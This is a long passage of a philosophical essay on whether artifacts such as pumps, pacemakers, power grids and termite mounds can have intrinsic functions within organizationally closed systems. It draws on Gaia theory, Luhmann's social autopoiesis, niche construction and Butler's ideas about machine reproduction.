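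Antoine Dussault and Frédéric Bouchard object that ecologists include disturbances such as fire in their accounts of ecosystems whether or not organisms control them, and that control comes in degrees. The defenders accept that they are revising how ecologists talk, and say that fire has a function if it is under at least some biological control. The revision seems worthwhile, because without it a river that supplies a town would have the same standing as the pump. The town depends on both but maintains the pump far more, if it maintains the river at all.

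Fire is a better precedent for the pump than the aphid's bacteria are. Symbiotic partners maintain themselves to some degree. *Vibrio* can live in the sea without a squid, and even *Buchnera*, which cannot live outside its host, copies its own DNA and makes many of its own proteins. An ordinary pump does not repair itself and starts to wear out when people stop maintaining it. A town is therefore not a symbiosis between people and pumps in the usual sense, though a pump can still be a functional part of the town, as a heart is of a body.

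*Function and normativity in social-ecological systems* (Nunes-Neto, Saborido and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach to farms, fisheries, gardens, small towns and big cities, which it treats as hybrid systems with human and ecological components. A waterworks with its engineers, river and pumps belongs on that list, but a pump would count as part of the system only if the other parts maintained it and it helped maintain them.

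### The whole Earth

*Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (Arthur and Wilkinson, 2026) defines Gaia as the system of all life and the non-living processes it interacts with. The Gaia hypothesis is that this system as a whole behaves in ways that generally benefit life, such as by regulating temperature. This does not by itself imply organizational closure, because a thermostat also regulates temperature and is not organizationally closed.

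In *Earth's Complexity Is Non-Computable*, Rubin and Crucifix (2021) make the stronger claim that the Earth has the organization of a living thing. They draw on autopoiesis, Maturana and Varela's term for a network of processes that produces the components that make up the network and its boundary, and on the biologist Robert Rosen, who distinguished what a process transforms from what does the transforming. For Rosen, a system is living if it produces everything within it that does the transforming. Rubin and Crucifix also conclude that no computer could fully simulate the Earth, but the Earth could be organizationally closed even if they are wrong about computation.

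Rubin, Veloz and Maldonado, in *Beyond planetary-scale feedback self-regulation*, offer a proof of concept that treats Gaia as a self-producing network of reactions. However, a network can regenerate all the substances it uses up without containing constraints that maintain one another. Montévil and Mossio similarly object that autopoiesis in general doesn't specify which constituents are closed, so it is hard to tell a living system from any other circular chain of transformations.

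*Closure of Constraints in the Earth System* applies the constraint-based definition directly and locates closure in the biogeochemical cycles taken together. These cycles carry elements such as carbon and nitrogen through organisms, air, water and rock. No single cycle is closed in the required sense, but each can keep its element moving only if the others also function. The Earth may be easier to treat this way than an ecosystem, because its boundary is much clearer.

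The proposal still lacks an account of what the constraints are. The atmosphere's oxygen level might be one, because it can stay steady while individual molecules come and go, but a river's flow can also stay steady while water passes through it. Anyone who counts the oxygen level as a constraint needs a reason not to count the river's flow, or the water cycle may again qualify as organizationally closed.

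In *From geochemical to biogeochemical cycles*, Moreno, El-Hani and Saborido (2026) give a more gradual account, in which local closed systems can stabilize larger networks and slowly change the planet's chemistry. They propose criteria for distinguishing closure from mere feedback. They also hold that closure at a higher level can stabilize structures that are not themselves closed. A pump in an organizationally closed town would be such a structure.

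Evolutionary biologists have a different worry about Gaia. Arthur and Wilkinson recount that critics such as Richard Dawkins and W. Ford Doolittle saw it as an extreme form of group selection with only one group. Natural selection normally works on a population, and there is no population of Earths in which the well-regulated ones leave more offspring. Doolittle has since become more sympathetic and tries to show that persistence can partly fill the role of reproduction in natural selection. Boyle et al. (2025) show theoretically how variants of biogeochemical cycles could "compete" through their effects on climate. Arthur and Wilkinson think that persistence matters, but that Gaia needs only to be consistent with evolution by natural selection, not derived from it.

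This objection concerns how a closed Earth could have arisen, not whether it is closed now. Likewise, a unique city might maintain itself even if selection among cities had not produced it.

If the Earth is closed, the rule of maximal closure seems to make every town and body part of that one closed system. But a town could still be a closed system nested inside the Earth, because its effect on the planet's carbon cycle is negligible, just as one cell's effect on a body is. This argument doesn't extend to the world's technology as a whole, which has a large effect on the carbon cycle. Even so, a large effect doesn't necessarily help maintain the cycle.

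## Whether the parts of a society are people or communications

A water company can outlast all of its original staff and equipment. Mingers notes in *Autopoietic Organizations and Social Systems* that such persistence led people early on to ask whether firms and societies are autopoietic, as cells are. The answer depends on what their parts are. A company doesn't produce the people who work for it, so if people are its parts, it doesn't seem to produce itself. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this difficulty by arguing that the parts of a society are communications. This places both people and machines outside society.

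### The definition and its six questions

In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela use the word "machine" for both living things and artifacts. They define an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produces components, which continuously regenerate the network through their interactions. The components also make the network a distinct unit in the space where they exist by determining where it operates.

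Their counter-example is a car. Processes go on inside a running car, but other processes made its parts, and those don't depend on how the car runs. They call such a machine *allopoietic*, meaning that it produces something other than itself.

They add that if a machine's output returns to it through the environment, anyone who describes that loop is describing a larger machine that includes the environment. The car, its driver, the garage and the factory together are therefore a separate system to test against the definition.

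In *Autopoiesis* (1974), Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe turned the definition into a key for deciding whether a system is autopoietic, and ran a computer simulation of a minimal system that meets the conditions. Whitaker's *Autopoiesis Checklist* (2001) sets out the key as six questions to be answered in order, and a "no" to any of them ends the test.

1. Does the unit have a boundary that we can identify by interacting with it?
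2. Does it have components?
3. Do relations among the components, and not just their separate properties, determine how they interact and change?
4. Do the components of the boundary form it themselves, through their interactions and their tendency to stay next to one another?
5. Do the unit's components produce those of the boundary, either from earlier components or by transforming or joining outside elements that enter through the boundary?
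6. Do they produce all the other components in the same way?

A cell passes the test. A membrane separates it from its surroundings, and it consists of molecules whose behavior depends on the other molecules around them. The membrane's lipids line up side by side because one end of each attracts water and the other repels it, so the boundary forms without anyone outside drawing it. Enzymes inside the cell make more lipids from food that comes through the membrane, and the cell also makes its own proteins and copies its DNA.

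Even a cell may not satisfy the sixth question, because it doesn't make its potassium ions. The 1974 wording first allows components that the unit does not produce, provided they are permanently needed to produce others, but then contradicts this by ruling out any unit with a component it did not produce. The first statement seems preferable, since a definition of life that excluded cells would be useless to biologists, but the second could be kept by not counting ions as components.

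We could define the water company's boundary by its fence, its payroll or its list of shareholders. These don't coincide, since a contractor may work inside the fence without being on the payroll. If we choose the payroll, the company has components and their arrangement determines how it works, so it passes the first three questions. But it fails the fourth, because employees don't form the payroll by staying next to one another. Contracts put them on it, and courts outside the company enforce the contracts. According to the key, a system that fails the fourth question has a boundary only because we are drawing one.

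Someone might reply that the managers who hire and dismiss people do form the boundary from inside. If we accept this, the fifth question is easier than it looks, because the key lets outside elements enter and become components. The company doesn't make human beings, but it may produce *engineers*. A school-leaver who joins the company and trains as an engineer is a little like food that becomes a lipid.

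The strict wording of the sixth question excludes the company if it bought the pumps. Under the lenient wording, the company might still count any pump as a component if it permanently needs that pump to produce its other components. Closure of constraints is less demanding, because it requires no self-made boundary and lets the parts maintain one another without having produced one another. A company could therefore fail this key and still have closure of constraints.

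### How Luhmann changed the parts

Luhmann began by separating the concept of autopoiesis from biology. *Niklas Luhmann's Adoption of The Theory of Autopoietic Systems* (2005) reconstructs his argument that a mind produces itself by producing thoughts, while a social system produces itself by producing communications. He held that thoughts and communications both have meaning but belong to separate systems, because no single mind can produce a communication.

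The reason is Luhmann's definition of a communication, which combines three things: information, an announcement of it (translators usually write "utterance"), and someone's understanding that the information was being announced. If the company posts a bill and nobody opens it, the company has made an announcement, but no communication has occurred. Understanding does not require agreement. A customer who reads the bill and refuses to pay has completed the communication, and her refusal begins another.

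Communications are events that end almost as soon as they happen, so a society lasts only if new ones keep following. Each new communication takes up something from earlier ones, as an answer takes up a question. In this sense, Luhmann holds, communications produce communications. He also thinks they produce the boundary of society, because anything that takes up an earlier communication is inside and everything else is outside.

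If the parts of a society are communications, people are in its environment. Salem, in *Niklas Luhmann, Observing Systems and Social Critique*, quotes Luhmann as saying that society is "composed merely of communications", while bodies and conscious events lie outside it. Society still needs people, just as a cell needs its environment.

Luhmann explains how people still affect society through *structural coupling*, an idea he takes from Maturana and Varela. On their account, an autopoietic system has no inputs or outputs. Outside events disturb it, but its own structure determines how it changes in response. When two systems keep disturbing each other, their structures come to fit, and the systems are structurally coupled. For example, an engineer's worry about a pump can enter the company's communications only as a report, which her colleagues may take as a complaint about the budget. Their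 reply then prompts thoughts in her that they cannot control.

Machines are also in the environment. A cracked pump has no effect on what people say to one another until someone notices the crack or finds that the taps have run dry.

Luhmann treated the economy as a system whose elements are payments. Suppose the water company pays a foundry £900 for a casting. In his scheme, the transfer is the announcement, the sum and the invoice it settles are the information, and the foundry understands it when it marks the invoice as paid. The company now has £900 less, so it needs payments from its customers before it can go on paying. The foundry has £900 more and can pay its workers, who can then pay their water bills. Each payment lets someone else make the next one, and the foundry accepts the money only because it expects others to accept it too.

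The iron, the furnace and the workers' thirst are not part of this chain. They give people reasons to pay, but a cracked furnace shows up in the economy only when somebody orders and pays for a new one. If the foundry gave the casting away, the economy would contain no trace of it, although the pump would work just as well.

In *Autopoietic Theory and Social Systems* (1995), Whitaker finds the scheme most persuasive for law, where communications are highly structured and constantly refer to one another. Whitaker explains in *The Observer #10* (1995) that Luhmann described law as closed in its norms but open in its knowledge. A court can decide whether the company is liable for a flood only by applying laws and earlier rulings, but it has to learn from outside whether a pipe burst.

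Legal scholars disagree about how to describe law in places where judges take bribes or favour their relatives. Some say that such law is allopoietic, because other systems determine its verdicts. Gunther Teubner, who did most to apply Luhmann's ideas to law, thinks a legal system can become autonomous by degrees. Luhmann insisted that a system is either autopoietic or not, just as a woman is either pregnant or not, a comparison he borrowed from Maturana.

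### What the inventors of the idea objected to

Varela thought it was a category mistake to call human institutions autopoietic, because social interactions do not literally produce components, as chemical reactions in a cell do, and societies have no boundary like a cell membrane. He thought a firm or a conversation was better described as held together by instructions and linguistic agreement. He wrote that such units could still be *autonomous*, with their own organizational closure.

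Varela's "organizational closure" means that interactions keep regenerating the network of interactions they came from and mark it off from its background, not that constraints maintain one another. Whitaker thinks that Luhmann's followers could avoid many of their problems by claiming only autonomy in this sense. They would no longer have to show that anything gets produced, but they would still need a boundary, because Varela's 1981 definition of autonomy includes one.

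Luhmann says the boundary doesn't have to be a surface, because communications separate themselves from everything else by referring to one another. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a membrane. But Maturana and Varela define a unit by the space in which its components exist, and Whitaker complains that Luhmann never fully defined that space for communications. Without that definition, it is hard to say when a communication has left one system and entered another. For example, the £900 payment belongs to the economy, but it also discharges a legal debt.

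Maturana objected that Luhmann had left out the people. In his introduction to *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana proposes that a social system is a group of living systems that interact as they keep themselves alive, and so form a medium in which they all do so. Under this definition, the self-production of its members is part of what a society is, and any explanation of how the society works has to include it. He and Varela never agreed on this subject, so the book lacks the appendix on society that they had planned.

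Part of Maturana's concern was ethical. He held that someone whose part in a social system doesn't involve his own self-production is not a member of it and is merely used by it. If he can't leave because his life is at stake, he is "under social abuse". Maturana also thought that societies drift towards totalitarianism unless people choose otherwise, because whatever keeps a society going becomes stable, whether or not it is good for anyone in it. *La teoría de sistemas autopoiéticos* (Aragón, 2011) therefore presents the quarrel with Luhmann as one about human autonomy. Luhmann thought his theory did better on this point, since people in the environment of society have more freedom than they would as parts of it.

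Another sociologist, Peter Hejl, kept people as the components of societies but rejected the claim that societies maintain themselves. Whitaker reports three of his reasons. A society does not generate its own members, because existing members generate new ones. The same person can belong to many social systems at once. People can also leave a society, whereas a liver cannot leave a body. These are good reasons to deny that a society of *people* produces itself, but they have little force against the claim that a society of communications does. They may even be the best argument for Luhmann's choice of communications as the parts.

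The strongest objection to Luhmann concerns what produces communications. People, or machines they have set up, do the signing and key-pressing that a payment requires. In *The Problems of Social Autopoiesis*, Mingers (1992) rejected as ill-founded Milan Zeleny and Kevin Hufford's earlier claim that social systems are autopoietic. He has also asked how Luhmann's communications could produce anything. *System Theory and Empirical Science* (2005) similarly objects that Luhmann can explain why there are communications only by saying that social systems produce their own elements by definition, which explains nothing.

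Luhmann conceded much of this. He replied that autopoiesis means only that one operation follows another within the same system, and that we need other ideas, including structural coupling, to explain what causes the next operation. The reply is consistent, but it makes the claim much weaker than the biological one, in which enzymes cause lipids to form. The payment to the foundry makes further payments possible and gives them some of their meaning, but the owner of the foundry could instead put the money in a drawer. Since what happens next depends on him, it seems misleading to say that the payment produced it.

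### The dispute since 2014

Urrestarazu (2014), in *Social Autopoiesis?*, returns to the six questions and asks what physical conditions, and what relations among components, would allow a social system to pass. He thinks answering this takes close observation of what happens inside the boundary, including which components are produced, where they are and when they interact, and that it isn't enough for a firm to appear to organize itself. One reply, *Can inter-human communications be modeled as "autopoietic"?* (2014), proposes instead to model how people's expectations of one another change as they communicate. It adds that minds and communications do more than disturb each other from outside, because each can reflect on the other.

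Cadenas and Arnold (2015), in *The autopoiesis of social systems and its criticisms*, defended Luhmann's extension of the concept, and the journal *Constructivist Foundations* published their article with a set of commentaries. The commentators did not agree on what the dispute was about. *Does Social Systems Theory Need a General Theory of Autopoiesis?* objects that Cadenas and Arnold do not make clear which concept of autopoiesis they want to extend or why sociology needs it. *Missing* argues that the concept is the wrong tool for studying human societies and that using it there damages the concept. By contrast, *Autopoiesis Applies to Social Systems Only* maintains that every organism is already a society of interacting components, so all autopoiesis is social. It treats these components as physical things that act, which also puts it at odds with Luhmann.

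Maturana also argued, in *What Is Sociology?* (2015), that sociologists should ask how human beings have come to leave the social way of living from which they arose. By "social" he meant relations of mutual care, honesty and collaboration. Luhmann's defenders answered that this would exclude most of what sociologists study, and that those who invent a concept have no authority over its later uses. Both replies seem right, but they show only that sociologists may use "autopoietic" in a new sense. A society that is autopoietic in that sense may lack the properties that made autopoiesis interesting in cells.

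### What happens to the power station

If Luhmann is right, society is closed and only communications are parts of it, so a power station has no function inside it, even if nobody in the country could communicate for long without electricity. The engineers' reports and the orders and payments for new turbine blades belong to society, but the turbine itself is part of society's environment, as sunlight is.

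Yet people maintain the turbine and not the sun, and on the organizational account this difference matters for function. Luhmann counts only communications as parts of a society, so he excludes the station, including its turbine, whether or not people maintain it. His theory therefore gives no evidence that the station lacks an intrinsic function.

Luhmann's closure also differs from closure of constraints. A constraint has to stay the same while some process runs, whereas an operation such as a payment is soon over. Contracts, price lists and licensing rules last longer and could well be constraints, but for Luhmann these are structures, and autopoiesis concerns only operations. Anyone who accepts that society is closed in his sense would still have to list its constraints and test them separately, and that test does not exclude turbines.

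Treating people as the parts of a society would still exclude the station, at least on Maturana's terms. He defines a social system as a collection of living systems, which leaves out machines, although he complained that Luhmann had left out people. Even if the station were a component of an autopoietic system, Maturana and Varela would deny that it had a function of its own, because they hold that functions and purposes belong to an observer's description of a machine, even when the machine is alive. Philosophers who think hearts have intrinsic functions disagree, so they cannot simply adopt the six-question key as a test for functions.

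Later writers in Luhmann's tradition say more about machines. *The order of technology* (Kallinikos, 2005) draws on Luhmann's view that technology works by *functional simplification* and *functional closure*. Simplification marks off a small domain and rebuilds it as a few reliable causes and effects, which closure then protects from interference. In a pumping station, for instance, a motor drives a pump and a valve limits the pressure, while walls, filters, stocks of spare parts and rules about who may enter protect this process from disruption.

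Functional closure makes a machine predictable but doesn't make it maintain anything, so it differs from organizational closure, although the two are easy to confuse. A watch, for example, is functionally closed because its case keeps out dust. Kallinikos also thinks functional closure is becoming harder to achieve, because the internet and large information systems connect processes that engineers used to keep apart, and a fault in one can spread quickly to others.

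Some of these systems also carry out the operations that Luhmann thought society consists of. Kallinikos describes how business software divides purchasing into fixed steps, from reviewing materials and checking prices to ordering, receiving the invoice and paying. Suppose the water company's software pays the foundry, and the foundry's software matches the payment to an invoice and buys more iron. One payment has led to another without anyone reading anything. If understanding requires a mind, no communication has taken place until someone looks at the accounts, which is hard to believe when the iron is already on its way. But software can understand if all that understanding requires is that a later operation take up an earlier one in the right way.

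The sociologist Elena Esposito, who also works in Luhmann's tradition, argues that algorithms can take part in communication without thinking as people do. A learning algorithm draws on what many users have written and done, and it can give someone information that was never in anyone's mind. Luhmann's definition leaves some room for this, because what a communication is depends heavily on the person who understands it. But even if a program's answer to a customer counts as part of society, the computer that runs the program and the engineer who services it remain in society's environment.

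## Whether artifacts belong to the organisms that make them

The smallest way to enlarge the boundary of a self-maintaining system is to add an artifact to the organism that makes it. A beaver and its dam might form one such system, and so might a person and her glasses. Treating them this way doesn't require deciding what a society consists of. Biologists have two well-known theories about whether things like dams belong to the organisms that make them, but they devised both to explain evolution, so neither directly establishes whether a dam has an intrinsic function.

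### The beaver's dam

An organism's phenotype is the set of its observable traits, such as the shape of a beaver's tail. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Richard Dawkins argued that a gene's effects can extend beyond the organism's body. For example, a gene variant that makes beavers build slightly higher dams also gives them larger lakes, where they can reach more food without crossing land where predators hunt. If these beavers leave more offspring, the variant spreads, just as it would if it had given them better tails. Dawkins therefore treats the dam as part of the beaver's phenotype.

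Dawkins, however, counts an artifact as part of an extended phenotype only if genes cause some of the variation among artifacts of its kind, and that variation affects how well those genes replicate. This rules out most buildings. Two architects may design very different town halls, but the difference probably doesn't come from their genes. Even if it did, a better town hall would not normally give its architect more descendants.

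The organizational account draws the line elsewhere. A hut that a hermit builds is not part of her extended phenotype, but it keeps her from freezing and she keeps it standing by patching its roof every autumn, so it seems to meet the three conditions for having a function. The dam meets them too if the beavers mend its leaks. So would a watch, in the unusual case where its owner mends it herself and depends on it for her living.

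By contrast, a moth's cocoon fits Dawkins's restriction well, because genes affect how caterpillars spin and a badly spun cocoon can kill its occupant. But the pupa inside cannot repair the silk. If a function requires continuing maintenance, as in the 2016 wording of C2, the cocoon has no function in the pupa, even though it is useful to the pupa.

### Niche construction

John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman developed the main alternative to Dawkins's view. In *niche construction*, organisms change their environment and so change the natural selection that acts on them or on other species. Laland and Sterelny (2006) also use the beaver to explain the difference. Biologists using standard models assess dam building like any other trait, by whether it benefits the genes behind it. Laland and Sterelny contrast their approach with the view of the biologist George Williams, who wrote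 that "organisms adapt to their environment, never vice versa".

Niche construction theorists hold that the dam also affects selection on the beaver's other traits. Once beavers live in lakes they have made, selection may favour different teeth, tails or ways of feeding. *What's new about niche construction theory?* therefore explains the fit between organisms and their environments by two interacting processes, natural selection and niche construction.

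Young beavers may also take over a lake earlier generations made. Biologists call this *ecological inheritance*, in which descendants receive an environment their ancestors altered, along with the selection pressures it brings. *Is Non-genetic Inheritance Just a Proximate Mechanism?* (Mesoudi, Blanchet and colleagues, 2013) lists it beside epigenetic and cultural inheritance as a form of non-genetic inheritance.

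Niche construction covers far more than extended phenotypes do. It includes by-products that did not help any gene spread, such as the seabird droppings that turn island shrub into grassland. To show that such a change has had evolutionary effects, *The niche construction perspective* requires a detectable evolutionary response in some recipient, which need not be the species that made the change. Dawkins groups the beaver's dam with the beaver's body, while niche construction theorists group it with the beaver's environment.

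Even if niche construction theorists are right that the dam is outside the beaver, it could still be one of the beaver's functional parts. In their theory, the environment is whatever exerts selection on an organism, and an organism can maintain something that exerts selection on it. We could count the dam as environment when explaining the evolution of beavers' teeth, and as part of a self-maintaining system when explaining why the dam is still standing.

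Ecological inheritance describes well how each generation of engineers receives the pumps and pipes of the last, but it doesn't establish that anything maintains them. The peat that *Sphagnum* moss leaves behind can last for thousands of years after the moss dies, and later plants inherit it whether or not anything maintains it.

### The termite mound

The biologist J. Scott Turner approached animal artifacts through physiology, asking what a structure does for the animals living with it now, regardless of its effect on their genes. In 2001 he argued that the mound of the African termite *Macrotermes michaelseni* is an organ of gas exchange.

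These termites grow fungus in an underground nest. They build a mound above it that can be several metres high and is full of broad tunnels. They enter these tunnels mainly to build and repair. The termites and the fungus use up oxygen and give off carbon dioxide. Gas would take about four days to diffuse two metres, so something has to move the air.

People have disagreed about what moves the air in a termite mound. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard study* recounts that in 1960 the entomologist Martin Lüscher proposed that the colony's heat drives stale air up and out. The architects of the Eastgate Centre in Harare based its cooling system on this idea. Turner pumped tracer gas into mounds and tracked how quickly it cleared. The rate seemed to vary with the wind, so he concluded that gusts push the air back and forth inside.

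Both theories relied on indirect evidence. In *Termite mounds harness diurnal temperature oscillations for ventilation*, King, Ocko and Mahadevan (2017) measured airflow directly in 25 mounds of an Indian species, *Odontotermes obesus*. Their sensor had three tiny glass beads in a row. They briefly heated the middle bead and compared how much warmth reached the other two to determine the direction and speed of the flow. They had to finish each reading within about five minutes because termites attack foreign objects and plaster them with mud.

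In the 78 channels measured near the surface, air generally rose slowly by day and sank faster at night. The thin outer parts of the mound warm and cool sooner than its core, so the circulation reverses between day and night. Carbon dioxide in the nest climbed to nearly 6% during the day, and the stronger flow at night cleared it. An abandoned mound had the same daily pattern, which rules out the colony's heat as the main cause. Blowing on a mound with a powerful fan did not measurably change the flow inside.

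These Indian mounds stood in sheltered woodland, so wind might still have mattered in Turner's windier savanna. Ocko, King and colleagues (2017), in *Solar-powered ventilation of African termite mounds*, therefore took 121 measurements in about 30 mounds of Turner's own species in Namibia. Airflow again followed temperature differences, with a correlation of 0.76. Wind mattered less, although it probably added to the fluctuations on windy days. Ocko and colleagues, who included Turner, suggest that his earlier results could still be right if termites open extra tunnels in some seasons, since the new measurements came from the dry season.

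The mechanism changed, but the claim that the mound is an organ remained, and both papers compare the mound to an external lung. On the organizational account, it does not matter whether the energy that moves the air comes from the colony or the sun. The mound guides the air without being used up, and the moving air helps keep the colony alive. About a cubic metre of soil washes off a large mound each year, and workers carry up more to replace it. The colony and the mound therefore maintain each other, even though the energy that moves the air comes from the sun.

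Air still circulated through the abandoned mound, but no colony remained to depend on it or repair the walls. The same flow of air can therefore have a function in one mound and none in another. A lung stops working soon after the animal dies, whereas a mound can keep circulating air until the rain wears it down. No single termite maintains the mound, so if the mound is an organ, it belongs to the colony.

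### A nose and a pair of glasses

The closest thing to a precedent for human artifacts is an example about a nose. Mossio and colleagues note that members of one species can keep themselves alive in simpler or more complex ways. A trait's *primary function* is its contribution in the simpler way of living, and a *secondary function* is a contribution it makes only in a more complex one. The heart's primary function is to pump blood. It might also have the secondary function of making a sound, if a doctor can use the sound to diagnose an illness and the treatment then helps maintain the heart. They say this more complex way of living includes "socio-technical interactions".

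The nose's primary function is to warm and moisten air, and it may have the secondary function of holding up glasses. It could still hold up glasses even if it could no longer warm and moisten air. Calling a function secondary therefore means only that it depends on a more complex organization, not that it is less genuine.

The same reasoning partly supports the claim that glasses have a function too. Holding up glasses can help to maintain someone only if the glasses themselves help to maintain that person. So anyone who accepts the nose's secondary function must also accept that glasses meet C1, the condition that a part must help maintain the system.

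C2 is harder to meet. If the system is only the wearer, she can wipe the lenses and tighten a screw, but she cannot grind a new lens, so her glasses are mostly just useful to her, as oxygen is, rather than functional. Her nose still has its secondary function, because her body maintains the nose. If the system also includes the optician, the glasses meet C2 more fully, but we then have to show that opticians and their customers maintain one another, and an eye test every two years is weak evidence of that.

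Glasses matter because they correct a particular person's sight. When her eyes change, the glasses can stop doing this even though they haven't changed at all, and someone has to renew the fit.

If glasses do have a function, correcting sight would seem to be a primary one. No simpler way of living contains glasses, so correcting sight is what they contribute to the most basic organization that maintains them. Holding up glasses would then be a secondary function of the nose.

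### Organs outside the body

In 1945, the mathematician and biologist Alfred Lotka took a broader view, treating the instruments that people make and use outside their bodies as *exosomatic* organs, in contrast to the organs a body grows. He thought humans now adapt mainly by improving these instruments, which can change far faster than anatomy.

The philosopher Bernard Stiegler built on this idea, calling the making of such organs *exosomatization*. In *Bifurcate*, which he edited with many collaborators, Stiegler (2021) argues that the present age is above all one of rapidly increasing physical, biological and informational entropy. He wrote the book's first chapter, on exosomatization, with Maël Montévil, the mathematician Giuseppe Longo and two biologists. Montévil also co-wrote the 2015 definition of closure, so the chapter connects work on exosomatization with work on closure.

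Stiegler calls technical objects *pharmaka*, from a Greek word that can mean both remedy and poison. A car may get someone to work and also fill her street with fumes. This matters when applying C1, because an artifact that people make, mend and depend on may still do them more harm than good.

A body grows its liver and keeps it alive, but strangers may make and repair a person's exosomatic organs. Someone who loses her phone could borrow another, whose upkeep would not depend on her. Calling the phone an organ describes how she uses it, but leaves open whether she and the phone maintain each other. Stiegler and his collaborators look to *localities*, meaning economic and political communities, to resist entropy. If they are right, such organs may be better described as belonging to the community than to the individual.

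### A pacemaker and a power grid

A pacemaker sits under the skin and sends small electrical pulses to a heart that would otherwise beat too slowly. It helps to maintain one particular body, and some patients would die without it. If location determined whether an artifact belongs to a body, the pacemaker would qualify far more clearly than the hermit's hut.

But the body does not maintain the pacemaker. It cannot renew the battery or mend a broken wire, so after some years a surgeon has to replace the device. The patient and her pacemaker therefore fail C2 when we take them alone, and the pacemaker is useful to her body without having an intrinsic function in it. The pacemaker does the job of heart cells that did have a function, but on the organizational account it could have one too only if the body sustained it, as it sustained those cells.

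A patient who goes to check-ups and agrees to surgery should not count as maintaining her pacemaker. If arranging a repair were enough, anyone who pays to have a watch mended would also maintain the watch, and C2 would exclude very few possessions. The requirement of direct dependence caused trouble in the case of the town's water supply, but it gives a sensible answer here. The surgeon performs the last step, so the system has to include the surgeon.

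Widening the system to include the clinic does not automatically make this particular pacemaker part of its organizational closure. The clinic maintains the pacemaker, but one patient makes little difference to the clinic. A thousand patients might keep a cardiology department open, in which case the pacemakers as a group could help maintain the people who replace them. The constraint would then be the whole population of pacemakers, as with the squid's glowing bacteria.

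A national power grid combined with one person is not even a plausible candidate for an organizationally closed system. The grid helps keep millions of people alive by running water pumps, refrigerators and hospitals, but no single person could maintain it, so for any one customer it is useful rather than functional. Even an engineer who spends her working life repairing power lines looks after only a tiny part of it.

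The termite mound is a much better model for the grid than the beaver's dam or the hermit's hut, because a whole population maintains and depends on it. Unlike power engineers, though, most workers in a termite colony are close relatives, so genes that improve their building can spread through the relatives who breed, and the mound can count as an extended phenotype. A better grid does not spread its designers' genes, so Dawkins's restriction excludes it, but the organizational account does not require the maintainers to be related.

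Organizational closure does require maintainers to depend on what they maintain, and grid engineers do. Their control rooms, workshops and telephones need electricity, so operators keep some power stations that can start without power from the grid after a total blackout. This kind of dependence can also cross national borders. A foreign factory that makes the grid's transformers may belong to the system if it relies on those sales, like a foundry that casts a town's spare parts.

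## Whether machines reproduce through people

Kant also argued that a watch is unlike an organism because it does not make other watches. But something can have a function without reproducing itself, as a heart does not make other hearts. Machines wear out, however, so a system of people and machines can last only if new machines replace the old ones. If old machines help to make their replacements, the system may be maintaining a *lineage*, a series of machines in which people make each one partly by copying or improving earlier ones.

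### Butler's clover

The English writer Samuel Butler took up the question while farming sheep in New Zealand, soon after he read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in 1863, he predicted that machines would replace people as the dominant beings on Earth. He noted that machines already helped make other machines, but he thought they would depend entirely on people to reproduce until they developed reproductive organs.

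Samuel Butler argued differently in "The Book of the Machines", part of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). These chapters present a treatise that led an imaginary country to destroy its machines. Its fictional author holds that machines already have a reproductive system, because other machines systematically produce nearly all of them. He answers the objection that people make them do it by comparing machines to red clover, which cannot reproduce unless a bumblebee carries its pollen. He points out that nobody concludes from this that clover has no reproductive system. He counts the bee as part of that system, and suggests that people may be part of the machines' system in the same way.

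The treatise also considers the objection that machines do not produce their own kind. Machinery makes thimbles, for example, but no thimble ever made a thimble. The author replies that a butterfly lays an egg, not a butterfly, and that most ants never breed at all. He also thinks it is misleading to treat a complicated machine as one thing. A steam engine is more like a city, because separate machines make each of its parts, which then have to be assembled. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, describes this as collective reproduction by groups of unlike machines. So on Butler's account, machinery reproduces as a whole, and machines and people share the work.

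The comparison with clover understates how much people contribute to the reproduction of machines. A clover plant supplies the pollen, the ovule and everything in the seed that makes it grow into clover. The bee only moves the pollen, and it doesn't need to know anything about clover. But engineers have to know how to build a steam engine, and if they all forgot, the existing engines would produce no new ones.

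In *Erewhon*, another imaginary author answers the treatise by saying that machines are limbs people keep outside their bodies, which makes man a "machinate mammal". A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. Butler had made much the same argument in 1865. According to this reply, only people reproduce, and they make new tools much as a body might regrow a limb.

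Someone who thinks machines have intrinsic functions could accept all of this, since a limb has a function without reproducing. But this reply leaves out the fact that Butler's treatise was meant to explain, which is that old machines help to make new ones, whereas a child's arms grow without help from its parents' arms.

### The bee in the twentieth century

McLuhan's *Understanding Media* (1964) also uses the bee comparison. It calls people the "sex organs of the machine world", who enable that world to evolve new forms. The reproducing unit is again machinery as a whole, but people now seem to do all the fertilizing. McLuhan also wrote that men have "always" played this part, which would extend the claim to the oldest tools.

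He added that the machine world repays people with wealth. This matters for closure because plants help to maintain bees, which live partly on the nectar they collect. Wealth is a less direct return, because other people pay it to those who make, own or run machines, and it doesn't always keep anyone alive.

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave a more detailed account of descent in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). He argued that new technologies are combinations of existing ones. For example, a jet engine combines a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine. In his account, the whole collection of technologies builds itself up, and human inventors do the combining. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kevin Kelly called the whole interconnected system of technology, including culture and institutions, the *technium*. He thought this system had tendencies of its own, although people still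 do the inventing and most of the building.

The physicist Robert Logan goes further in *The Teleodynamics of Culture, Language, Organization, Science, Economics and Technology (CLOSET)* (2015), arguing that each of the six things in the title creates, maintains and reproduces itself. He calls them obligate symbionts, meaning that they cannot live without a host, in this case people. People supply all the energy, and in return the six help people acquire energy and do work. A language reproduces when people learn it by imitation. Tools survive if they help a society to survive, and otherwise they disappear.

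Logan holds that these things differ from living organisms only in needing human energy, but they also need people to copy them. The *Buchnera* bacteria inside an aphid copy their own DNA, whereas a hammer copies nothing. His account of selection also doesn't show that tools maintain themselves. If people keep the tools that help them and drop the rest, their choices are enough to explain why useful tools last.

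### How much outside help is too much

Biologists have had to decide what counts as reproduction in organisms much stranger than clover. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) starts from three rough criteria. Reproduction produces a new individual, particular earlier individuals play the main causal role in producing it, and those parents are of broadly the same kind as the offspring. He notes that these criteria could also apply to nonbiological things.

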